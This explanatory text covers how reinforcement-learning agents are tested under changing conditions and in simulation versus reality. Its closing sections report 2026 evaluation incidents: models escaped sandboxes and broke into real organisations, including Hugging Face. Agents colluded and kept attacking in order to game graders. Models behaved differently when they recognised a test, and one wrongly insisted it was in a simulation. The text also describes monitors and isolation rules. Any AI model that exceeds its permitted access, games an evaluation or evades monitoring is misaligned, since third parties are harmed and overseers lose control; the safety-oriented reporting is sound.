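An agent that stays at 0.60 throughout scores 0.60. The table compares these two agents with two variations on the first.

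| Agent | Average before | Average after | Lowest point | End | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls and partly recovers | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| The same, but less good before the change | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| The same as the first, but with a smaller fall | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Steady | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The first agent scores higher than the steady one mainly because it ended at 0.80. Its performance before the change also raises its score a little, although that doesn't measure how well it performed afterwards.

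In the third row, the agent that fell only to 0.50 scores lower than the one that fell to 0.30, even though their averages and final performance are the same. The formula reduces the penalty when an agent gains a lot from its lowest point, and a deeper fall makes that gain larger. The score also leaves out the immediate loss, so a developer who cares about the worst moment after a change needs the separate measurements, which Wibowo and colleagues recommend reporting alongside the score.

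### Three algorithms and five kinds of change

Wibowo and colleagues tested the score on agents that had to find a goal in a 30-by-30 grid with ten obstacles and could see only the cells around them. They trained the agents with three algorithms: DQN, which estimates the return of each action and learns repeatedly from stored experience, and A2C and PPO, which adjust the policy directly from recent experience. After each agent had trained for 250 episodes, the researchers changed one of the five factors of the interaction and let the agent learn for another 150 episodes. They repeated each experiment five times.

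The table gives the average scores.

| What changed | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state: the agent starts on the right side of the grid, not at the bottom | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Observation: the agent's view is shifted by one cell in both directions | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Execution of the policy: the program rounds the numbers that decide the action | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Dynamics: the obstacles move by one cell at every step | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
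| Reward: each step costs more, and the goal and the obstacles count for less | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.54 |

Of the changes tested, DQN recovered best from moving obstacles, which harmed PPO most. DQN's success rate averaged 96% before the obstacles began to move, fell to 66% and ended at 91%. PPO's fell from 73% to 29% and ended at 40%. A tester would have chosen DQN after trying only moving obstacles, but PPO after trying only the shifted view.

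Changing the reward also lowered performance, although the researchers measured how often the agent reached the goal, not its return. Unlike a frozen policy, these agents kept learning from the new reward, so their behaviour changed.

Five runs is a small sample, and Wibowo and colleagues note that several differences between the algorithms are small compared with the variation between runs. The success rate was a moving average over the previous 50 episodes, so a single episode could change it by at most 2 percentage points. All the measured immediate losses were within that limit, even where performance later collapsed, so the experiment shows little about how much performance the agents lost at first.

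The average recovery times are also hard to interpret, because they mix real times with 0 for runs that needed no recovery and 150 for runs that did not recover. PPO's average after the rounding began was 30 episodes, but four runs at 0 and one at 150 would give the same average, so there may have been no run that took close to 30 episodes to recover. The 90% target was also higher than the averages that A2C (81%) and PPO (73%) had reached before the change, so these agents had to do better than before to count as recovered.

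### Comparing with a run in which nothing changed

PPO was still improving when the rounding began. Its average success rate then rose from 73% to 81%, but it rose more in the control runs, which had no change. Without those runs, the rounding would seem to have helped, because a tester couldn't separate its effect from that of further training.

The comparison is known as difference-in-differences:

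$$\text{effect} = (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{changed run}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{control run}}$$

If the success rate rises from 70% to 75% in the changed run and from 70% to 85% in the control, the effect of the change is 5 − 15 = −10 percentage points.

Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance*, recommend comparing a run in which conditions change with a control run in which they don't, for tests in simulation. In a deterministic simulator, two runs with the same random seeds are identical until the tester changes something, so the control shows exactly what would have happened without the change. Outside a simulator, nobody can observe the same agent both with and without the change.

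They also argue for plotting performance over time, because an average can hide differences between agents. In their example, three agents have the same average return of 10 while conditions slowly get worse, but one holds steady at 10 and another starts highest and ends lowest.

To compare agents when the tester doesn't control the timing of changes, Fujimoto and colleagues extend each agent's recent trend into the future and add a range that should contain 99% of later results. They count one agent as better only if its forecast is higher and the ranges don't overlap. The forecast assumes that the trend continues, so it can't account for a new kind of change.

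The experiments used agents that had finished learning. In one, five agents jointly managed a simulated power system. Replacing one or two of them with agents from another trained group made little difference, but replacing three caused a sharp drop in performance. Replacing one with an untrained agent caused an even larger drop. A performance curve that stays low in such a test shows a lack of robustness, because these agents had no way to adapt. To measure adaptation, the tester has to let the remaining agents learn to work with the new ones.

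### How large a change can an agent learn to handle?

The grid experiment tested one size of each change. In *Testing the Plasticity of Reinforcement Learning Based Systems*, Biagiola and Tonella (2022) looked for the boundary between changes that an agent can learn to handle and changes that it can't. They call this ability to adapt plasticity. Their tool, AlphaTest, varies physical properties of the environment, such as the masses of the cart and pole in Cart Pole.

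Every test takes a lot of computation because the agent has to train in the changed environment. AlphaTest gives it half of the original training time and repeats the training three times. The agent counts as having adapted if its average return is at most 20% lower than in the original environment in more than half of these runs.

The search has four steps:

1. The tool increases (or reduces) each value by itself until the agent fails without further training. This is only a quick way to find a suitable step size.
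2. It multiplies the values by these steps to form a coarse set of combinations, and trains the agent on them in random order until it reaches one to which the agent can't adapt.
3. It then takes that failure and a known success, at first the original environment, and replaces one value with the midpoint between the two. After training the agent there, it keeps the result as the new failure or the new success. It continues until the two are close together, for example within 5%.
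4. It records this pair as a point on the boundary and returns to step 2 until no combinations are left.

Biagiola and Tonella illustrate the third step with a cart of mass 1 and a pole of mass 0.1. Suppose the agent can't adapt when the cart's mass is 10 and the pole's is 4. The tool first moves the cart's mass halfway back to 1, which gives 5.5, and leaves the pole's at 4. One run in three succeeds, so this pair becomes the new failure. The tool then moves the pole's mass halfway back to 0.1, which gives 2.05. Two of three runs succeed, so when the cart's mass is 5.5, the boundary lies between pole masses of 2.05 and 4.

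AlphaTest saves time by assuming that heavier masses are always harder to adapt to. If the agent couldn't adapt to one pair of masses, the tool skips any pair in which both are larger. In tasks with two varied values, this let it skip between 43% and 89% of the combinations. When both methods tested about the same number of combinations, AlphaTest found more points on the boundary than random testing in 11 of 12 comparisons.

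Finally, the tool divides the range of values into a grid, estimates the untested cells from their neighbours, and reports the share of cells to which the agent can adapt, called the adaptation volume. For pole length and friction in Cart Pole, the volume was 29% for PPO, 27% for DQN and 12% for SAC, an algorithm that also rewards the agent for varying its actions. All three adapted to the highest friction tested but none to the longest pole, so a developer would know to monitor pole length. The percentages depend on the range, which the researchers set separately for each task, so a volume of 1% in Mountain Car doesn't mean that the agent is less adaptable than one with 29% in Cart Pole.

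These tasks are small, and the original training took between one and four minutes. Even the smallest search trained the agent on about 18 combinations, three times each. For an agent that takes a week to train, those 54 runs could take half a year if run one after another.

### Are old skills lost?

After each successful adaptation, AlphaTest puts the agent back in the original environment. If it earns a return more than 5% lower than before, it has lost some of its old skill. Biagiola and Tonella call this a regression, also known as catastrophic forgetting. The tool reports the share of adaptable cells in which most of the adapted agents keep their old skill.

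| Task and algorithm | Cells to which the agent can adapt | Share of these in which it keeps its old skill |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole, PPO | 29% | 95% |
| Cart Pole, SAC | 12% | 86% |
| Cart Pole, DQN | 27% | 76% |
| Mountain Car, PPO | 1.0% | 55% |
| Mountain Car, SAC | 0.2% | 82% |
| Mountain Car, DQN | 0.4% | 80% |

In Mountain Car, the algorithm that adapted to the most changes also forgot the most. Biagiola and Tonella suggest that DQN and SAC forget less because they store old experience and keep learning from it, which PPO doesn't do. But PPO forgot the least in Cart Pole, which doesn't fit this explanation. The settings may also matter. To protect old skills, the researchers reloaded the stored experience of DQN and SAC, reduced DQN's random exploration, and limited how far each update could change PPO's policy. They also checked that further training in the unchanged environment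 did no harm.

More training helps an agent adapt to new conditions but can make it forget more of its old skill. Biagiola and Tonella doubled the extra training time for the weakest algorithm in each task. In Cart Pole, the adaptation volume grew by 47%, and the share where the agent kept its old skill fell by only 3%. In Mountain Car, the volume grew by 23% and the share fell by 21%.

The new conditions that make an agent forget old skills can form isolated regions. DQN adapted to poles between about 1.2 and 1.7 long, but after adapting to lengths in part of that range, it could no longer balance the original pole. It kept that skill after adapting to other lengths. AlphaTest could miss such a region when it skips a combination, because it copies the result on old skills from the combination that it did test. A developer who expects certain conditions, such as alternating wet and dry ground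 for a car, should train and test the agent on exactly those conditions.

### Testing a program that learns while people use it

Some programs never stop learning, and then no single policy exists for the tester to approve. Demougeot, Trouilhet and colleagues, in *Scenario-Based Testing of Online Learning Programs*, propose testing the program that does the learning. They write the requirement as

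$$\forall D \in \text{Scope}:\ P_1(D) \Rightarrow P_2(M_D)$$

D is a sequence of experiences, M_D is the model the program builds from D, and P₁ and P₂ are properties the tester chooses. For example, if a robot's training routes never use a certain corridor (P₁), the robot should later find its way without that corridor (P₂).

Each test has a learning phase and an evaluation phase. Demougeot and colleagues applied the method to OCE, a program that combines whatever software components are available around a user into small applications. The user accepts, changes or rejects each suggestion, and OCE learns from this by reinforcement. One of their scenarios concerns Mary, who is booking a meeting room:

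1. Text, voice and touch input are all available. The test tells OCE that Mary prefers voice.
2. The voice component disappears. The test tells OCE that she now accepts text.
3. Voice returns. OCE should suggest it again.

The last step checks that OCE hasn't lost the first preference while learning the second. The test specifies in advance what Mary would accept, so nobody has to answer the program in person. Someone who knows the application can write such a scenario without knowing much about machine learning.

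Holding back a random part of the data for testing, as is common in machine learning, wouldn't work here because the order of events matters. A reinforcement-learning agent also sometimes deliberately tries an unusual option at random, so one wrong suggestion in step 3 may not be a fault. Demougeot and colleagues raise this problem. To account for it, a tester can repeat the whole scenario, including the learning phase, and count how often the agent returns to voice.

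### Learning an unfamiliar game: ARC-AGI-3

For language models, the best-known test of learning from new experience is ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. In its small interactive games, the model gets no instructions. It has to work out by trial and error what its actions do and how to win, then use that knowledge on harder levels of the same game. Its weights stay fixed, so all its learning takes place in the context. The test has no earlier performance to use as a baseline, so it measures how efficiently a model learns rather than how well it recovers after a change.

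The score depends on how many actions the model needs. Under the rules at the launch, the human baseline for a level was the number of actions taken by the second most efficient of the people who played it for the first time. If the baseline is h and the model finishes the level in a actions, its score for the level is

$$\min\left(1, \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

If the baseline is 20 actions, a model that needs 40 scores 25% and one that needs 200 scores 1%. An unfinished level scores 0, and later levels count for more than earlier ones.

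According to the ARC Prize Foundation, people can solve 100% of the games. A typical person wouldn't necessarily score 100%, because someone who takes twice as many actions as the baseline would also get only 25% for that level.

The foundation's revised paper *ARC-AGI-3* (April 2026) reports that the best model at the release scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation gave two results on the same day for OpenAI's new model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

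The difference comes from the harness, the program that passes each new state of the game to the model and carries out its actions. The foundation's Standard harness treats models from all companies alike. Its Provider Adapter harness also uses features that OpenAI designed for managing the context. Such features control what information stays available to a model during a long task, for example by replacing old turns with a summary. The Next Web stresses in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (September 2026) that the higher figure does not reflect a later improvement in the model.

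Context management probably matters so much because a model with fixed weights has no information about a new game except what is in its context. If a turn on the first level reveals that a switch opens a door, and that turn is later dropped from the context, the model has to use more actions to rediscover it. Because the ratio is squared, this repetition lowers the score sharply. The two totals don't show which of OpenAI's features made the difference. Testing that would require further runs, each with one feature switched off.

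The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models. The 99.9% figure is for the model with OpenAI's context management, so it is relevant to developers whose products will use the same features. A developer who uses the model with a different harness can't assume either figure will hold and would need to test that combination.

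## Do results from simulation hold in the real world?

Developers run most tests of robots and cars in simulators, where a crash does no damage and a computer can run thousands of episodes overnight. A good result in a simulator does not establish that the policy will work in the real world, or that the simulated test predicts which failures will occur there.

An agent can have the same success rate in simulation and in the real world but fail in different situations. Suppose the parking car fails from 20 of 100 starting positions in simulation, and from 20 of the same 100 in a real car park. If the real failures are unrelated to the simulated ones, only about four positions will cause failures in both, so a developer who fixes the simulated failures will leave most of the real ones unfixed.

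### Where simulators go wrong

A simulator calculates motion from simplified equations. It may use one value for the grip of a whole road, or assume that a motor performs the same on a full battery as on a nearly empty one. Simulated camera images are usually cleaner than real ones and lack effects such as sudden glare.

Delays are easy to overlook. A real car's computer takes time to process an image, and the steering and brakes take time to respond. At 10 m/s, a car with a total delay of 0.1 seconds travels a metre before it reacts.

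Other road users are harder to simulate than the car. A tester can replay recorded traffic, but the recorded drivers can't react to the agent. If the agent brakes earlier than the car that made the recording, the driver behind may run into it. The tester can instead model how drivers react, but the result then depends on that model, as it did in the accelerated driving tests of Feng and colleagues. Proofs that assume particular equations of motion depend on those equations in the same way.

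### The same tests on a virtual and a physical car

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, ran the same tests on a one-sixteenth-scale physical car and a simulated copy. The car used a camera to follow an 11-metre track at up to 5 km/h. The researchers matched the simulated camera's height, field of view and frame rate to the real camera's, and built the simulated track from a picture of the real one. Three types of network learned to steer by imitating a human driver, not from reward. In normal conditions, all of them completed 50 laps without leaving the track.

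The researchers then degraded the camera images in 19 ways, each at five levels of severity, while the car was driving. With three networks, this gave 285 tests in each environment. The table shows how many laps the car completed without leaving the track.

| Change to the images | Tests | Passed in simulation | Passed on the physical track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60 | 15 | 17 |
| Blur | 75 | 21 | 13 |
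| Weather, such as fog or snow | 60 | 4 | 7 |
| Brightness, contrast or colour saturation | 45 | 18 | 7 |
| Lower resolution or distortion | 45 | 30 | 35 |
| All | 285 | 88 | 79 |

The overall pass rates, 31% and 28%, were close, but individual results agreed much less closely. Stocco and colleagues gave each failure a severity score, based on where the car left the track and whether it got back. The score was the same in both environments in 165 tests (58%), worse for the physical car in 76 (27%) and worse in simulation in 44 (15%). They also followed up 86 tests that the car had passed in simulation and found that the physical car had failed 25 of them.

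The opposite happened with adversarial images, in which a pattern designed to mislead the network covers every camera image. The severity was the same in both settings in 20 of 36 tests, and worse in simulation in the other 16. One network completed all 12 laps with these images on the physical track but only four in simulation. Stocco and colleagues suggest that the natural variation in real images makes such patterns less effective. They conclude that developers can test for these attacks in simulation alone. That seems reasonable for finding weaknesses, although 36 tests is a small sample and many of the simulated failures would never occur on the track.

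Even in normal driving, the physical car followed a less smooth path than the simulated one and corrected its steering more often. Yet the steering angles that the networks chose had statistically indistinguishable distributions in the two environments. A tester who compared only those angles would have concluded that the simulator was accurate.

The simulator causes only part of the disagreement. The researchers trained a separate network for each environment, so two networks of the same type may have had different weaknesses. They also ran each test for only one lap, so chance may explain some of the disagreement.

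### Does a simulator rank policies correctly?

More recent studies compare the success rates of several policies in simulation and on real robots. *RoboWorld* (2026) tested eight robot policies in a learned simulator similar to DreamTest's world model, using the starting conditions of RoboArena, a benchmark that compares policies on physical robots. The simulated and real scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.989, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship. Their rank correlation was 0.970. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of eight lowers the rank correlation from 1 to 0.976, so the two rankings were nearly identical.

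In *WorldComposer* (2026), which covered four types of policy on three tasks, the Pearson correlation was 0.91.

Simulated and real success rates can be highly correlated and still differ. If every policy scored ten percentage points lower in simulation, the correlation would still be 1. *DREAM* (2026) found a similar pattern with three types of policy on two tasks. Simulated success was 7 to 14 points below real success in all cases except one, but the comparison between policies held. A developer could use such a simulator to choose a policy but not to predict how often it will fail in the real world.

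*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) adds that Pearson correlation is unstable when the policies have similar real success rates, and that it doesn't directly measure whether their order is right. Many researchers therefore also report the mean maximum rank violation. As *SimFoundry* (2026) explains, this takes each policy, finds all the others that the simulator ranks wrongly against it, and records the largest real difference in score among them. The final figure is the average over all N policies:

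$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{j\,\in\,W_i}\ \lvert x_i - x_j\rvert$$

Here x is a policy's real score and W_i is the set of policies that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to policy i. A policy with no such errors contributes 0. Suppose three policies succeed in 80%, 60% and 55% of real episodes, and in 60%, 40% and 45% of simulated ones. The simulator reverses the last two, which differ by 5 points in reality, so the result is (0 + 5 + 5) / 3, or about 3.3 points. The Pearson correlation is 0.91. The simulator correctly identifies the best policy, and confusing the other two would lower the real success rate by only 5 points.

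The real-world measurements are uncertain too. *PolaRiS* (2025) used 20 real runs and 50 simulated ones per policy in each of six paired environments. If a policy succeeds half the time, its success rate measured over 20 runs has a standard error of 11 percentage points. Tests on the real robot could therefore easily rank two policies that differ by 5 points in the wrong order.

A simulator can also help a developer decide when to stop training. In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025), one policy for packing toys performed best after 5,000 training steps and much worse after 7,000, both in simulation and in reality.

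All these studies compare success rates, so they show which policy is better. They don't show that a policy fails from the same starting positions in simulation and in the real world, and the small car's results are a reason to check.

### Calibrating the simulator

One way to reduce the error is to fit the simulator to recordings of the real system. The tester replays the recorded commands in the simulator and adjusts its parameters θ, such as friction and delay, until the simulated motion is as close as possible to the recorded motion:

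$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \sum_t \lVert x_t^{\text{real}} - x_t^{\text{sim}}(\theta)\rVert^2$$

Different errors in a simulator can produce the same mismatch with a real recording. Suppose a real car travelling at 10 m/s takes 11 metres to stop, while the simulated car, which brakes at 5 m/s² without delay, takes 10. The real car could have weaker brakes (about 4.5 m/s²) or a delay of 0.1 seconds before braking. At 20 m/s, it would take 44 metres to stop with the weaker brakes and 42 with the delay. The tester therefore needs recordings at several speeds, and should keep some of them out of the fitting to check the result.

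When testers can't determine a value exactly, they can run the policy with many values from a plausible range. If the car parks safely with every delay up to 0.15 seconds but not with longer ones, the developer knows to measure the delay on the real car. Developers can also vary the parameters during training, although the indoor-training effect suggests that this isn't always the best preparation. In either case, the range covers only the effects that the simulator includes, so changing the friction value, for example, won't reproduce mud on the camera lens.

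### From the simulator to the road

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the tester connects real components to the simulator. For example, a car's own computer might receive simulated images at the speed of the real camera and send back steering commands. The test exposes processing delays and rounding errors that don't occur on a powerful desktop computer. Stocco and colleagues also use the term for tests of a complete physical car. Testers can also combine real and simulated elements in other ways, such as flying a real drone among simulated obstacles.

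According to Stocco and colleagues, manufacturers test self-driving cars in simulation, then on private closed tracks and then on public roads. Each stage is more realistic and more expensive, so developers have to choose which tests to repeat. Repeating only the tests that failed in simulation would have missed all 25 that the small car passed in simulation but failed on the track.

Stocco and colleagues tried using the network's uncertainty to select which simulated tests to repeat on the physical track. They ran the network 64 times on each simulated image, with different parts switched off at random, and measured how much the steering angle varied. Of the 86 tests that the car had passed in simulation, 42 had above-median uncertainty. Repeating only these on the track would have found 21 of the 25 failures, whereas a random choice of 42 would have found about 12. They report the four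 missed failures as 5% of the tests, but four is 16% of the 25 failures.

### Which failures survive a change of model?

A simulated crash may depend on a difference of a few centimetres, so replaying the same recorded traffic after a small correction to the simulator may produce a near miss instead. In *Robust Testing for Cyber-Physical Systems using Reinforcement Learning*, Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023) therefore trained an opponent that reacts to the car under test and can adjust its attack when the car behaves slightly differently.

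They also proved when a failure will survive. Suppose the car must stay at least 4.7 metres from the vehicle in front, and the opponent reduces the distance to 3.2 metres. The car has broken the rule by a margin τ of 1.5 metres. If the relevant distances in the changed system always stay within ε of those in the original, the rule will still be broken whenever

$$\varepsilon < \tau$$

The proof assumes that the opponent has finished learning and that someone knows ε for the whole episode. Nobody can read ε for a real car from the simulator.

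Qin and colleagues tested the idea in a grid game in which the opponent has to catch a fleeing agent. They trained the opponent on a 4-by-4 grid against an agent that moved two cells at a time, and it caught the agent from 68% of the starting positions. When the agent moved three or four cells at a time, the opponent caught it from 73%. On a 10-by-10 grid, the opponent caught it from only 9%, compared with 0.3% for an opponent with a random policy.

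Another experiment divided each cell of a larger grid into smaller ones without retraining the opponent. The opponent caught the agent from 89% of starts when each cell became a 3-by-3 block and from 78% when it became a 5-by-5 block. All of these tests, and others with cars in CARLA, took place in simulation, so they show transfer between models but not to a physical vehicle.

A tester can apply the same idea without the theorem by rerunning each failure with slightly different friction, delays and positions. A crash that occurs in 95 of 100 variations deserves attention before one that occurs in three. But a failure that disappears in the reruns may still occur in the real world if all the variations share the same simulation error.

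### Language models that recognise a test

For a language-model agent, the simulation may consist of invented files, websites and companies. The model may notice this and behave differently than it would in real use. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI, found that awareness of being tested made models less likely to act covertly, for example by hiding information from the user. The rate of bad behaviour in a test may therefore be lower than the rate in real use.

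A model that recognises a test could also behave worse, if it concludes that its actions can't hurt anyone. This is particularly dangerous when the model mistakes the real world for a simulation, as happened in 2026.

### Tests that reached real organisations

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack computer systems. The models were supposed to have no internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got past the isolation, compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. They obtained limited private data. Agents that should have worked separately also communicated and shared their findings.

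OpenAI identifies attempts to cheat on the test as a main cause. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other during the attack. Many agents already had the right answer but continued the attack, with no gain in score, because they wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had obtained the answer.

The tested system also differed from the product. OpenAI tested the models without safeguards that its customers' versions have, and later found that the production instructions and surrounding software could make such attacks more than 100 times less likely. OpenAI had not connected its monitoring of the models' written reasoning to these tests. It estimated that this monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

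The disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth case, from January, and said a wider search of about 481 million transcripts had found nothing else as serious.

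### What did the models believe?

At first, Anthropic thought these were mainly operational failures, because the models had mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. It revised this view in September. One model, Claude Mythos 5, had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. Anthropic now describes this as biased reasoning, combined with a reckless willingness to cause harm to finish the task. It also says it should not have drawn such strong conclusions from what the models wrote about their beliefs.

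To test the effect of those beliefs, Anthropic restarted the models from points in the original runs and changed what they read. One internal research model had stopped its attack when it realised that the target was real. When Anthropic restarted it from that moment, it stopped within ten turns in only 5.5% of runs. It always stopped when its reasoning began with a statement that the company was real, and never stopped when its reasoning began with a statement that everything was simulated.

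Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission. In repeated runs, it continued to act against the company's system about 69% of the time. Further evidence that the company was real only reduced this to 67%. A notice prohibiting access reduced it to 23%, and in those cases the model mostly read without changing anything. A direct instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. Convincing a model that its surroundings are real may therefore not be enough to make it stop.

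Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. The newer models took such an action only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true this time. The result can't show what they would do if they reached a real system again.

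### Isolating the tests

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out what the company now asks of organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against cyberattacks:

- The test runs in a closed environment without internet access by default, and the tester verifies this before every evaluation.
- Before the evaluation, the model tries to escape from the environment under close human supervision, ideally inside a second closed environment.
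- The tester confirms that the task can be solved.
- The instructions state which systems and actions are allowed. They tell the model not to use the internet instead of claiming that it has no access.
- A monitor follows the run, alerts a person and ends the exercise if the model goes outside the permitted scope.

The third requirement is to check that failures are valid, as testers must also do for robots, but here an impossible task can also push the agent towards systems outside the test. Agents also need a working way to give up. In the January case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible and tried to end it, but another configuration error prevented this. The model then broke into a third party's system.

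OpenAI's new controls are meant to ensure that breaking through one barrier doesn't by itself give access to the internet or other internal networks. The company now requires that its more capable models' written reasoning be monitored in all evaluations and reinforcement-learning training where they use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

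Monitors can fail for the same reason as the model. Anthropic's new reasoning monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident when run on the old transcripts, because the model's claim to be in a simulation was persuasive. A tester can still detect a connection to the real internet by checking network traffic, which doesn't depend on what the model writes.
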